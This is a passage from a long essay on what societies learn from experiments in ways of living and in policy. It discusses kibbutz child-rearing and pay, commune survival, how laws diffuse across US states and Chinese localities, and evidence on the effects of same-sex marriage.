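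These figures entail that communal sleeping is bad only if we add that secure attachment is good for children, and a determined collectivist might reply that loosening family ties was the purpose. But the kibbutz educators, drawing on psychoanalysis, had said that sleeping apart would protect children from conflicts with their parents and be good for their mental health. They would have valued that result, and the evidence went against their prediction. This is enough for Dewey's test. Scientific data don't entail a theory either, and a value judgment is in doubt if the people who hold it would not, on reflection, accept what it leads to.

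A parent who did not care whether infants were distressed would learn nothing from this study. Few parents are so indifferent, but experiments can still correct people only through something else they care about.

### Contentment as evidence

Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, a study of adaptive preferences, takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people deprived for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their satisfaction hides how much they lack. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently.

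Elster's own account suggests one reply. If people want something and are free either to have it or to do without, a lack of alternatives does not explain why they want it. Kibbutz members could compare kibbutz life with other ways of living to some extent, since they met other Israelis during military service and, especially from the 1980s, many worked outside. But leaving was expensive. Ran Abramitzky, an economist whose grandparents were kibbutz members, told Stanford Magazine that people who left could take their brains but not their house or their share of the swimming pool.

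Nussbaum's reply was to judge lives partly by what people are actually able to do and be, such as living in good health, regardless of how content they say they are. The sleep studies that Aviezer and colleagues review are useful here because a young child's sleep does not depend on belief in socialism. One study followed children aged one to six who moved from communal sleeping to their parents' homes. A year later they slept as soundly as children who had always lived with their families, even though many of the homes were overcrowded.

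Adaptation may also explain why people gave the practice up. Women led the campaign to bring the children home, but Aviezer and colleagues report that collective child care had never freed them from the main responsibility for children. Men did not become caregivers, and many women, frustrated by the jobs open to them, turned to motherhood instead. Their preference may have been an adaptation to a kibbutz that had failed to give them equality, rather than a sign that they had tried equality and liked motherhood better. If so, we can learn little from their experience about what women would choose in a kibbutz that had succeeded.

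### When the experiment changes the judge

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people what they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Her best-known ordinary example is becoming a parent. A childless person can't fully know what parenthood would be like, and a parent may be glad of the choice only because parenthood changed what she wants. Paul suggests that people should choose partly based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

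That may help a person deciding for herself, but outsiders who want to learn from the result still have to decide which of her judgments to believe. The kibbutz founders made this especially hard because they hoped to create a new kind of person who would put the group first. If they had fully succeeded, these new people would presumably have approved of the system that made them.

Kibbutz members' values moved away from equality and socialism after the debt crisis. Abramitzky and colleagues compared kibbutzim that the crisis hit hard with others that it hit less, using election results from 149 kibbutzim and surveys of thousands of members. In the harder-hit kibbutzim, the ratio of non-left to left votes rose by 18 percentage points, and members became more favourable to unequal pay and less favourable to socialism. The change lasted more than two decades and was greater among people who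 had been adolescents or young adults at the time. Debt relief restored members' trust in the kibbutz leadership within about seven years, but not their faith in equality. After a kibbutz introduced market wages, its members' values moved further in the same direction.

Abramitzky and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that members saw the crisis as proof that an egalitarian economy could not last. If so, they may have drawn the wrong lesson. The kibbutzim can be compared because the crisis hit some harder than others for reasons that apparently had little to do with members' earlier views, such as how the kibbutzim had financed themselves. But those hit less hard also shared income equally, so equal sharing cannot by itself explain why the others fared worse. In market economies, crises usually make people want more redistribution, so people may tend to blame whichever system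 they live under when things go wrong.

The evidence from the pay reform is better because members lived under both systems. Marginal Revolution's *The Capitalist Kibbutz* (2022) quotes an earlier version of the research, which found that members reported better economic conditions and a stronger work ethic after the reform. Even groups that stood to lose in relative terms, such as older members, came to view the reform more favourably. Self-interest does not easily explain this, though they may simply have got used to the new arrangement, as their parents had to the old one.

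Paul's problem is less severe for a value that people hold both before and after they change. Support for equal incomes and joint ownership fell sharply after the reform, but support for mutual guarantee, the principle that the community provides a safety net for everyone, grew stronger. Members believed in it both as socialists and later as earners of market wages, so an outsider has more reason to trust that judgment than their earlier enthusiasm for full equality or their later disappointment with it.

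### Who joins and who leaves

A community's opinion of itself can change as people come and go, even if nobody's values change. If 60 members of a 100-person commune like the life and 40 don't, approval rises from 60 to 86 per cent when 30 of the unhappy members leave.

Selection in the kibbutzim also affected their economies. In *Testing Self-Selection in Migration*, Abramitzky followed people who joined or left kibbutzim between the 1983 and 1995 censuses. Those who joined had been earning less than similar people who did not, and those who left were better educated than those who stayed. The later wages of less educated people who left suggested that they, too, were more able than their schooling indicated. Equal sharing makes both movements likely, because the most productive members give up the most income under it and the least productive gain the most. In *The Limits of Equality* (2008),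 Abramitzky also found that productive members were the most likely to leave. Wealthier kibbutzim kept their members more easily, as they had more to lose by leaving.

Simply comparing incomes is misleading. If a kibbutz became poorer than a nearby town, equal pay might have made people work less, or the hardest workers might have moved to the town. The difference matters to a society thinking of adopting equal pay. If equal pay makes people work less, the society should expect the same problem. If it makes the hardest workers leave, the result depends on whether they have somewhere better to go, and a large country is harder to leave than a village.

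Researchers can reduce the problem by following people who leave and by studying people who never chose to join. The founders were committed volunteers, and later applicants went through long trial periods, but the founders' children were born there and were less idealistic. By the 1990s, members were complaining about shirkers. This suggests that equal sharing had relied partly on the unusual people who started it, though later generations also had more tempting job options outside.

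The infants in Sagi and colleagues' study did not choose where to sleep, but the parents of those who slept communally might have differed from the parents of those who slept at home. The researchers found no significant differences between the groups in the infants' temperament, the mothers' education, the quality of daytime care or how the mothers played with their children. The home-sleeping infants had spent more time apart from their mothers, but this did not account for the result. The kibbutzim with communal sleeping also voted to end it within two years of the study, and many had delayed mainly because they could not yet afford bigger homes. So the two groups of parents probably had similar ideas about children. Kibbutzim short of money may still have differed in some way the researchers did not measure.

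### Does survival show that a way of life is good?

When outsiders can't measure well-being, they often ask how long communities last. Studies of American communes usually find that religious ones last longer. *Where Have All the Communes Gone* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites an earlier study of 143 communes active between 1776 and 1900, which found that 63 per cent of religious communes lasted ten years, compared with 17 per cent of secular ones.

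In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) tested whether burdensome demands on members help communes last longer. They collected data on the rituals and restrictions of 83 nineteenth-century American communes, including rules about food, dress and contact with outsiders. In theory, people who accept such burdens show that they are committed, which helps others trust them and discourages free riders. Religious communes that demanded more did last longer, but extra demands made no difference among secular communes.

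Bader and colleagues studied more recent communes and got a less clear result. They traced 454 communes listed in a 1995 directory and found that 86 per cent of the religious ones still existed in 2000, compared with 78 per cent of the others. After they allowed for a commune's size, age, land ownership and several other features, religion no longer had a statistically significant effect. They concluded that religion has no simple, direct effect on survival. This is a little too strong, because missing data had reduced this analysis to 233 communes, and it still gave religious communes about one and a half times the odds of surviving. A moderate advantage remains quite possible. They also left out 96 communes that they could not trace, many of which had probably closed.

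However much longer religious communes last, their survival is poor evidence that they are better places to live. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge, whom Bader and colleagues cite, argued that members of a secular commune expect a better life now and leave if they don't get it, while religious communes "postpone potential failure until the next life". If this is right, religious communes last longer partly because living there cannot disprove their central promise. For Dewey, that would make their survival less informative. Strict demands also create a selection problem because they keep out all but the most devoted, who would be the last to leave anyway.

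### What an outsider could conclude

An outsider can judge communal sleeping fairly confidently. Hundreds of kibbutzim tried it, and nearly all gave it up, including those of the more strongly socialist movement. Infants slept worse and were less often securely attached, and the parents who knew the practice best voted to end it. Most did so before Sagi and colleagues published, so they were relying more on what they had seen at home and in the children's houses than on this research. Anyone who shares those parents' concerns has good reason not to leave infants with a rota of watchwomen at night.

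That conclusion does not apply to collective child-rearing as a whole. Aviezer and colleagues found that good group care during the day, with several caregivers, need not harm children's relationships with their parents or their social skills. The kibbutzim also did not show what would have happened if the same familiar person had come to each child every night. In a later paper, *Balancing the family and the collective in raising children*, Aviezer, Sagi and Van Ijzendoorn called communal sleeping "predestined to end". Yet for decades many thoughtful parents believed it was good for their children, and they changed their minds only after living with it.

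The lesson about equal pay depends more on circumstances. The kibbutzim showed that volunteers can share income equally for several generations and live fairly well, but that this becomes difficult when the founders' idealism fades and the most able members can earn much more elsewhere. A cooperative that adopted the system would probably need committed members, a way to choose them, and something valuable that people lose by leaving. But the kibbutzim did not show that equal pay is unjust. Someone who thinks it is the only fair arrangement could accept all of Abramitzky's findings and conclude that fairness requires sacrifices. It would be harder for them to explain why so many people who had shared their view and lived by it gave it up while still believing in a safety net.

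The kibbutzim that still share equally would be the best place to look for an answer, because they went through the same decades and many of the same pressures as those that stopped. Researchers can no longer make that comparison for communal sleeping, because almost no kibbutz still practises it.

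## Do states try new policies and learn from one another?

Mill's argument covers few laws, but Brandeis thought states should experiment with laws too, and he said so in a dispute about ice.

In 1925 Oklahoma declared the making and selling of ice a public business. A newcomer needed a licence from a state commission, which could refuse it if existing firms met the town's needs. The New State Ice Company, which had a licence, sued to stop a man named Liebmann from selling ice in Oklahoma City without one. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Liebmann in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). They considered ice an ordinary private trade, like a grocer's or a baker's, and held that a state could not take away a constitutional liberty on the ground that it was running an experiment.

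Brandeis dissented, though he was not sure the law was wise. The country was in a depression that many people blamed on unbridled competition, and some wanted to stop firms from adding capacity to industries that already had too much. Brandeis wrote that nobody knew whether this view was sound and that the remedy might be worse than the disease, so he thought a state should be allowed to find out. He recalled that people had once used flying as their standard example of the impossible, and he credited trial and error with the triumphs of physical science. In a federal system, he wrote, "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory", "without risk to the rest of the country". Cai and Treisman (2007) note in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* that his remark has since been used in the Supreme Court to defend state control over matters as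 different as assisted suicide, medical marijuana and the procedure for jury trials.

Brandeis claimed that a state could experiment without risk to the rest of the country. This is plausible for ice, since a bad ice law in Oklahoma would hardly trouble Ohio, but the experiment still burdened Liebmann, who had never agreed to it. Brandeis also implied that other states might learn something, but Oklahoma's record was less encouraging on this point. After seven years, the company's lawyers credited the law with better conditions in the industry, while Liebmann's lawyers replied that the ice firms could have improved their machinery without it. Arkansas had passed a similar act, but its supreme court struck out the power to refuse licences, so there was no second full trial to compare with Oklahoma's. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, reply to Brandeis that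 an experiment that poses no risk to the rest of the country may also bring it no benefit.

### Four ways a law can spread

States adopt one another's laws through learning, competition, imitation or pressure.

When officials learn, they look at how a law has worked elsewhere and let that influence their decision. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (Karch, 2024) gives the example of state officials who learned in the late 1990s and early 2000s how to insure poor children cost-effectively. Karch adds that lawmakers also learn which policies help a politician's career. This differs from learning how well a law works, because voters may re-elect the people who passed it either because they were satisfied with its results or simply because they liked the sound of it.

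Competition spreads laws without anyone asking whether they do good. Lawmakers may cut a tax because a neighbouring state did and they fear losing businesses, even if the cut is hurting that state's schools. In imitation, lawmakers copy a state because it is prominent or because copying is easy. *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf, 2002) retells the best-known case, California's Fair Trade Law of 1931, which ten other states copied word for word, including two serious typographical errors.

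Pressure to adopt a policy comes from someone with money or authority, usually the national government. From 1966 the federal government paid between 50 and 83 per cent of the cost of Medicaid, a health insurance programme for poor people, in any state that joined. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, report that 26 states joined within a year and nearly all within four. States could refuse, but they would give up a great deal of federal money.

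If Kansas adopts a law a few years after Oklahoma, it may have studied Oklahoma's results, feared losing business, followed a fashion or responded to the same federal grant. Only the first of these, learning, counts as uptake, but all four can produce the same pattern of adoption across states. Kansas may also have reached the same solution independently because it had the same problem.

### Why a state might wait

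States have the same reason to watch and wait that Robson saw in individuals. Suppose a trial costs the first state 10, and what people learn from it is worth 1 to each of 50 states. The country would be 40 better off, but the state that runs the trial would lose 9, so no state starts. If all 50 states shared the cost, each would pay 0.2 to gain 1. Even 11 states could come out ahead by sharing it, but each would do better still by staying out and letting the others pay. A state will go first alone only if it expects to gain more than 10 for itself, as some of Wyoming's legislators perhaps did when they gave women the vote.

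The same problem affects politicians. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, asked whether federalism promotes innovation when politicians want to be reelected. Callander and Harstad credit her with the pioneering formal analysis, which showed how free-riding weakens a politician's incentive to experiment. A governor takes the blame if an experiment fails, but if it succeeds, governors elsewhere can soon offer their voters the same policy.

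Strumpf's model compares states that decide for themselves with a central government that must use one policy everywhere. When there is only one new policy to try, and the states are numerous or similar, the central government experiments more because it counts the benefit to everybody, whereas each state hopes that another will go first. When there are several new policies, separate states may do better. Each state can learn from its neighbour's trial by watching, so it learns more by trying something different than by repeating that trial. The wish to benefit from others' experiments, which discourages trials of a single policy, can therefore encourage states to try different policies. This is the best theoretical support for Brandeis, but it applies only when there are several new policies to try.

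Callander and Harstad consider both whether states experiment and which policies they try. Their model has two states. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose a new policy has an even chance of success, is worth 1 to any state that ends up with a working version, and costs 0.3 to try. A state on its own would try it, because the expected benefit is 0.5. But if its neighbour is already trying the same policy, a second trial helps the state only when the neighbour's fails and its own succeeds. That happens a quarter of the time, so the second trial is worth only 0.25 to the state, less than its cost. More generally, if the chance of success is *p*, the state prefers to wait whenever the cost is more than *p*(1 − *p*). The two states together would want the second trial, because both could use a success, which makes the trial worth 0.5 to them combined.

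Now suppose the states want different things. One prefers a market-based health reform and the other a more redistributive one, so a neighbour's version suits each state less well than its own. With these numbers, each state will run its own trial if the neighbour's version would be worse for it by at least 0.2. Both trials succeed in a quarter of cases, and having its own version then saves the state that 0.2. This adds 0.05 to the value of its trial, which raises the value to the cost of 0.3.

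Each state therefore has a reason to make its policy less attractive to the other, so that the other can't just wait and copy it. In the model, fairly similar states do this even when it means moving away from the policies they prefer. Both would be better off choosing more similar policies, because each could then make better use of the other's success. States that differ more don't need to discourage copying. When trials require few enough resources, a moderate difference between the states is better for both than none.

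A state that fits a policy closely to its own circumstances and tastes usually makes it less informative for other states, and nobody pays the state to do otherwise. This part of the model applies even if, as seems likely, few governors design health plans to deter neighboring states from copying them.

Callander and Harstad suggest that a national government could help by later choosing one state's policy and imposing it on all of them. States would compete to have theirs chosen, which could encourage them to experiment more and to pick policies with wider appeal. Glick (2014) notes in *State policymakers tend to look for lessons from their neighbors* that Massachusetts's health reform became a model for the federal Affordable Care Act, though that does not show that Massachusetts was competing to have its policy chosen. Imposing one policy also forces some states to give up a policy that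 suited them better, and once every state has the same law, nobody can compare it with an alternative.

### Who pays for going first?

American states pass new laws constantly, so either the free-rider problem is less serious than it looks or somebody is solving it. Tyler and Gerken (2021), in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, argue that national networks of interest groups, activists and funders do most of the work of enacting new state policies, and that these groups are now the real laboratories. In Iowa, for example, the 2016 elections gave Republicans control of the whole state government for the first time in nearly two decades, and they soon changed the law on public-sector unions. Their bill drew heavily on a proposal from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative organisation. A think tank in a national network published briefs supporting it, and the state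 chapter of a national campaign group pressed lawmakers to pledge their support.

In the worked example, such a group solves the problem. If it has members in all 50 states, it can hope for the full gain of 50, so it is willing to pay 10 for the first trial. It can also lower the state's costs by supplying a finished bill, research and talking points.

But a group like this usually knows which policy it wants before the trial begins. It will publicise a success, but it has little reason to pay for a careful study of a failure or to recommend a rival's policy. It also pushes for its policy wherever it has political influence, whether or not that is a good place to test it. The country may therefore get many experiments but miss the most informative ones. Barrett and Buchanan describe this problem of selection bias.

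### How 602 laws spread

DellaVigna and Kim tracked 602 laws across the 48 contiguous states from the 1950s to 2020. They took 549 from an existing database and 53 from economists' research papers. The laws include a uniform act on transferring property to minors and the recent expansion of Medicaid.

They first looked at which states pass a law before any other. California did so most often, but the much smaller Connecticut was near the top, Texas and Florida were in the middle, and neither population nor income predicted which states went first. Large and rich states would be expected to lead if trials were expensive, so this suggests that going first costs a state less than the free-rider argument assumes, or that others bear much of the cost, as Tyler and Gerken's account would imply. Since 1990, Republican-voting states have more often introduced the laws that other Republican-voting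 states go on to adopt, and the same is true of Democratic-voting states.

To study how laws spread, DellaVigna and Kim took each state without a given law and looked at which other states had it. They identified the nearest third of the other states, the third most similar in population and economy, and the third most similar in presidential voting. They also grouped states by which party controlled the government. Then they checked whether adopters were over-represented in each group. If 16 states have a law, for example, we would expect by chance that about five of them are among a given state's 15 nearest. If ten are, the law is probably spreading locally, and the state may be more likely to adopt it next.

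From the 1950s to the 1990s, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law was whether nearby states had adopted it. In the 1970s the coefficient for nearness was 0.36, compared with 0.10 for similar voting in presidential elections. Nearness still mattered about as much in the 2010s, at 0.42, but similar voting had risen to 0.48. Control by the same party, which had mattered little and inconsistently before 2000, was now the strongest predictor, at 0.64. A coefficient of 0.64 means that a state's odds of adopting a law are nearly twice as high when states run by the same party have adopted it far more often than chance would predict as when they have adopted it about as often as other states. This applies to states where one party holds the governorship and both houses of the legislature, and states with divided government do not follow one another in this way.

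DellaVigna and Kim illustrate the change by simulating the spread of a law that begins in California. Under the patterns of the 1990s, the law spreads mainly through the West. Under the patterns of the 2010s, Utah and Arizona are less likely to adopt it, and it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast.

Laws also spread faster than they used to. The baseline chance that a state without a law would adopt it in a given year rose from 3 per cent in the early decades to 5 per cent recently. More laws now reach between 11 and 20 states within ten years, but the share that reach more than 20 has not changed. This pattern would fit laws spreading quickly among states run by the same party and then stopping.

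A state that follows its own party may still be learning. A Democratic legislature may study Democratic states because they want the same things, which makes their successes more relevant. DellaVigna and Kim tested part of this explanation using surveys of voters' policy views and migration between states, a rough measure of the flow of information between them. These explained some of the influence of geography and presidential voting, but almost none of the influence of party control, whose coefficient fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. They also found that, since 1990, gaining full control of a state has raised the chance that the state adopts a law associated with the controlling party, relative to the other party's laws, by about 2 percentage points over the next four years. Between 1950 and 1989, gaining full control made no difference. So parties now seem to influence state laws in ways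 that voters' preferences do not explain.

Under the Affordable Care Act, states could extend Medicaid to adults with incomes up to 138 per cent of the poverty line, and the federal government paid the whole cost at first and 90 per cent later. States with more Republican voters joined later or not at all, although a larger share of their residents stood to benefit. In the 1960s, when federal funding for Medicaid was less generous, a state's politics did not predict when it joined. Similarly, party control did not predict which states adopted vaccination laws from 1980 onwards, but it did predict which adopted rules such as mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic.

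DellaVigna and Kim say they do not know how well most of the 602 laws worked, so they cannot tell whether good laws spread further than bad ones. They could classify most of the laws from economists' papers as effective or ineffective, and party politics had come to matter more for both kinds. That is discouraging but not decisive, because an effective law might still spread faster than an ineffective one among states run by the same party.

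If legislatures mostly copy states that share their aims, they can find better ways to achieve them, but they will seldom take up evidence that the aims themselves are mistaken. The earlier pattern was better in this respect, because a conservative state and a liberal one that share a border can easily see how each other's laws turn out.

### Officials who look at results

Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, tested whether states learn from one another using the Children's Health Insurance Program, a federal scheme that left much of the design to the states and whose results they could compare. The study paired each state with every other in each year from 1998 to 2001 and checked whether one changed its programme to resemble the other's. States were more likely to copy successful programmes than failing ones. Neither fashion nor federal pressure explains this well, unless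 the fashionable states also happened to be the successful ones. Success mattered most for changes that lowered costs, and for changes made by legislatures rather than administrative agencies.

Surveys also suggest that officials pay attention to what other states do. Strumpf cites one in which state legislators said they evaluated other states' policies before proposing their own, and another in which administrators said they were often in touch with their counterparts elsewhere. But people tend to describe their own decisions as well informed, so documents written before a decision are better evidence.

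Glick and a co-author studied research briefs on about 60 issues, written for policymakers in New Hampshire and Vermont. Students at Dartmouth College wrote them at officials' request, because both states have very few legislative staff. Nearly all the briefs mentioned other states' policies, and 80 per cent described at least one in detail. The students focused disproportionately on nearby states, mentioning the average New England state 12.6 times and the average state elsewhere 5.4 times. But they cited California's successes more often than any other state's.

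New Hampshire and Vermont seldom adopted the policies in the briefs. Perhaps nobody took much notice of the briefs, or perhaps legislators read about other states' laws and decided against them, which is also a way of learning from an experiment. Studies of diffusion usually count adoptions, so they miss this kind of learning, even though avoiding other states' mistakes is a large part of the purpose of policy experiments.

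An experiment in Brazil by the economist Jonas Hjort and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes, and this made the mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The mayors were chosen at random, so neither competition nor party loyalty can explain the difference. The letters were an easy case, because they are cheap, bring in money and meet little opposition. In a related experiment, mayors gave more weight to larger studies but did not, on average, distinguish between studies from rich countries and from poor ones, so they gave little thought to whether what had worked elsewhere would work for them.

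### China's policy trials

A central government can also try different policies in different places, as China has done on a very large scale. This ought to solve the free-rider problem, because the ministry that orders a trial is responsible for the whole country and gains from whatever it learns. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used nearly 20,000 government documents to identify 633 trials that central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020. A ministry typically chose a few provinces, cities or counties as "experimentation points" and sometimes added more in later waves. It then either extended the policy to the whole country, as happened with about 54 per cent of the policies, or quietly dropped it.

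The Chinese agency that oversees many of the country's policy trials says the sites should be fairly representative of the country. But in about 81 per cent of the trials, the sites were richer on average than the places that did not take part. In about half of all trials, the difference was too large to put down to chance. In 2011, for example, the government began testing a market in carbon permits in five cities and two provinces, all among the most developed places in China, and extended it nationwide ten years later. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias towards richer sites to officials' own interests. Local leaders with good prospects of promotion were keener to take part, and ministers' political connections affected which places they chose.

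Local leaders also worked unusually hard to make the trials succeed. Their governments spent almost 5 per cent more on the relevant policy area during a trial, but not when the policy went national. A mediocre policy can therefore look good in a trial run by a rich city with extra money and an ambitious leader.

Wang and Yang tested whether ministries allowed for all this when they read the results. They looked at trial sites that had good luck unrelated to the policy's merits. Some received a windfall from land sales during a trial, and others got a new leader with stronger career incentives. In both cases the policy was more likely to go national. When a policy went national, the places that gained most were those that resembled the trial sites, and poorer regions tended to get policies that ministries had tested in richer ones.

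In about three trials out of ten, the government had set out a detailed timetable for extending the policy nationally before the trial began, so some of these trials may not have been real tests. Others clearly could lead the government to reject a policy. A reform of county finances reached 1,246 counties over more than ten waves, and the government still decided not to extend it to the rest. The ministries therefore learned something, but less than they could have from 633 trials, and what they learned was biased towards optimism. By contrast, nobody coordinates the trials in American states or makes sure that anyone learns from them, but the richest states show no similar tendency to go first.

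Local governments in China also adopt policies from one another without waiting for the central government. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced new policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020 and found that about 80 per cent began locally. When the official who had created a policy left the area, adoption elsewhere immediately fell by about 40 per cent. The official's departure would not make the policy work less well, so much of its earlier spread must have come from the official's efforts to promote it. Cities also copied each other less when their leaders were competing for promotion, so competition does not always encourage learning. Luo and colleagues suggest this is why Shanghai auctions car licence plates while Beijing allocates them by lottery.

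Since 2013 the central government has taken more control, and local officials have become twice as likely to repeat its directives word for word. Luo and colleagues find that centrally set industrial policies suit local conditions less well than locally set ones. In one case, orders from the centre led provinces with little wind to build wind farms. Policies ordered this way can spread quickly without anyone having learned that they work in the places that adopt them.

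### How much diffusion is learning?

Nobody has measured what share of laws spread because officials saw that they worked, but states rarely repeal the laws they adopt. Repeals are so rare that the database that supplied most of DellaVigna and Kim's laws does not record them. If states regularly judged laws by their results, they would probably repeal more of them, as some American states did with their bans on alcohol in Mill's day. Repeals may be rare because many laws work tolerably well, and because legislatures can amend a bad law or stop funding it without repealing it. Still, so few repeals among hundreds of laws give reason to doubt that states learn much from the results.

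Learning probably accounts for a modest share of the spread of policies between states, and a larger share for some kinds of law than for others. The clearest evidence comes from children's health insurance and tax reminders, where officials broadly agreed on the aim and could see within a few years whether a policy was achieving it. The evidence is much weaker for laws the parties disagree on. Those laws are also more likely to raise moral questions, and a legislature can learn a great deal from its neighbours without learning anything about those questions. For example, an official might discover how another state insures poor children more cheaply and still not know whether a state owes them insurance.

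## Have moral disputes been settled by watching the places that changed first?

Moral judgments have sometimes changed greatly after a few places acted on a different view. The share of Americans who considered gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40 per cent in 2001 to 71 per cent in 2022, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). During those years same-sex couples gained the right to marry, first state by state and then, in 2015, nationwide. Fuerstein thinks these marriages help explain the change.

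### Practice first, agreement later

Fuerstein sees a weakness in debate, which is that people judge a reform partly by how they picture those it would help, and they form that picture under the rules the reform would change. While the law denied gay couples a family life, most heterosexual people had little experience against which to check what they had heard about such families. Arguments for same-sex marriage therefore faced a prejudice that the ban had helped sustain. He thinks imagination has the same limits, so people can't test a reform just by imagining it.

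On his account, reform begins with a group that finds its situation intolerable. Its members work out what is wrong and how it might be fixed, and persuade enough other people to gain some power in a court, a legislature or a workplace. They use that power to make a change, often a small one at first. The change alters who meets whom and on what terms, and some people whom the arguments had not persuaded come to see the group more accurately and with more sympathy. They may then support a larger change.

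This process could apparently make people approve of anything. If the United States had segregated its races more strictly in the 1950s, white people would have known fewer black people, thought worse of them, and perhaps found the stricter rules even fairer. Fuerstein raises this objection himself and replies that in a democracy harmful changes tend not to last, because some of the people they hurt will recognise the injury, explain it to others and organise against it. A good change removes some of the ignorance behind the opposition to it. He admits that neither tendency is guaranteed and that both may take generations.

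Fuerstein's reply is reasonable for groups that can speak, vote and organise. Segregation in the American South lasted for most of a century, but he could answer that the South was hardly a democracy while it kept black citizens from voting. The reply is much weaker for people who can't complain, such as young children.

### What opponents of same-sex marriage predicted

Same-sex marriage arrived in small steps, which Badgett, Carpenter and colleagues trace from Denmark in *A review of the effects of legal access to same-sex marriage*. In 1989 Denmark created registered partnerships, which carried nearly all the rights of marriage but not a church wedding, adoption or access to assisted reproduction. The Netherlands opened marriage itself to same-sex couples in 2001. In the United States, Hawaii offered a limited set of rights in 1997, Vermont created civil unions after a court ruling in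 1999, and Massachusetts became the first state with same-sex marriage in 2004, also because of a court ruling. The Supreme Court extended it to the whole country in 2015 in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, so for eleven years Americans in different states lived under different marriage laws. The early states tested a slightly weaker reform than the one the country eventually adopted, because the federal government did not recognise their same-sex marriages until 2013.

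Opponents of legalising same-sex marriage predicted harm to religious freedom, to public budgets, to children raised by same-sex couples and to other people's willingness to marry. Mitt Romney, then governor of Massachusetts, told Congress that the change might affect children's development "and thereby future society as a whole", according to Good Morning America's *20 years of marriage rights for same-sex couples. Research disputes apocalyptic fears*. Some gay and lesbian critics thought marriage was a patriarchal institution, and expected that joining it would stigmatise those who stayed unmarried and weaken efforts to make marriage less necessary.

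The most exact prediction came from 100 scholars of marriage, in a 2015 brief to the Supreme Court. Gene Schaerr, the lawyer who filed it, summarised their case in Public Discourse (2015). The scholars argued that to include same-sex couples, the law had to stop defining marriage as the union of a man and a woman, and that people had learned from this definition to marry before having children and to give each child a mother and a father. They expected the loss of the definition, rather than the example of same-sex couples marrying, to put other people off marriage. They thought men would be affected most, because men need more encouragement to marry. They predicted that heterosexual marriage rates would fall by at least 5 per cent over a generation, so that nearly 1.3 million more women would never marry and nearly 600,000 more children would effectively have no father.

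### Whether it happened

The scholars thought the fall had already begun. Schaerr reported that since legalisation, marriage rates among opposite-sex couples had dropped by 5.1 per cent in Vermont, 7.3 per cent in Connecticut, 8.9 per cent in Massachusetts and 9.2 per cent in Iowa. But marriage had been growing less common in the United States for decades, so these figures suggest the law had an effect only if rates fell less in similar states without same-sex marriage. The brief instead compared them with the national rate, which had recently been fairly stable, according to a passage quoted in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Broad support for marriage laws reflected in numerous briefs at Supreme Court*. A national average is a poor guide to what would otherwise have happened in Iowa and three New England states. Schaerr also cited a 36 per cent fall in Spain, but he noted that Spain had made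 divorce easier at the same time and conceded that correlation is not causation.

Dinno and Whitney (2013) made a better comparison in *Same Sex Marriage and the Perceived Assault on Opposite Sex Marriage*. They used marriage rates from all fifty states and Washington, D.C., from 1989 to 2009 to estimate whether a state's rate of opposite-sex marriage changed, immediately or later, after it introduced same-sex marriages or civil unions. They found no significant effect. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few states had allowed same-sex marriage by 2009, and most of those had done so only recently.

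By 2024 there was much more evidence. A review for the research organisation RAND, led by Benjamin Karney and Melanie Zaber, found 96 studies that had measured some effect of legalising same-sex marriage, and every one reported either a benefit or no effect (*These researchers examined 20 years of data on same-sex marriage*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). The team then ran its own analysis, treating each state as a separate natural experiment. Zaber explained that many of the older studies covered only the first few states to legalise, so people in West Virginia or Wyoming could fairly say that results from New England might not apply to them.

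The new analysis found that marriage became more common after legalisation. Axios' *Study* (2024) reports that same-sex weddings alone could not explain the increase, and that there was no consistent evidence of more divorce. Zaber suspects the public argument reminded heterosexual couples of the benefits of marriage, such as hospital visits and health insurance, but she says the team could not test this.

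The total of 96 studies overstates the evidence against the opponents. The largest group of studies measured whether gay people and same-sex couples were better off, which is important but was not what Schaerr's scholars disputed. Fewer studies examined everybody else's marriages, but their findings are consistent and contradict the brief's claim that a fall of 5 per cent was already visible. The brief's forecast for a full generation cannot be fully tested until 2034, thirty years after the first same-sex weddings in Massachusetts. If norms are weakening slowly, researchers will find it hard to tell, because every American state has had same-sex marriage since 2015 and none is left for comparison.

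So the evidence against the predictions of early harm is about as strong as social science can usually provide. There is little evidence on the gay and lesbian critics' worry. Badgett and colleagues note that couples who can choose between marriage and another legal status mostly choose marriage, but that does not show how people who stay unmarried have fared. The results also give no reason to reconsider to someone who believes on religious grounds that marriage can only join a man and a woman, because that belief does not depend on marriage rates.

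### Why people changed their minds

Americans may have come to accept same-sex marriage because they saw its results, because they got to know gay couples, because legalization made it seem acceptable, or because older opponents died and younger supporters took their place. These explanations can all be partly true, but only some involve learning from an experiment.

Support for same-sex marriage rose too quickly for the replacement of older people by younger ones to explain all of the change. In Gallup's surveys, it rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022. Roughly 45 per cent of adults in 2022 had come of age since 1996. If all of them had supported same-sex marriage, and support among the other 55 per cent had stayed at 27 per cent, the total would have been about 60 per cent. It could have been higher, because the people who survived from 1996 were younger than the average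 adult of that year and probably more favourable to begin with. But the younger adults were nowhere near unanimous, so many older people must have changed their minds.

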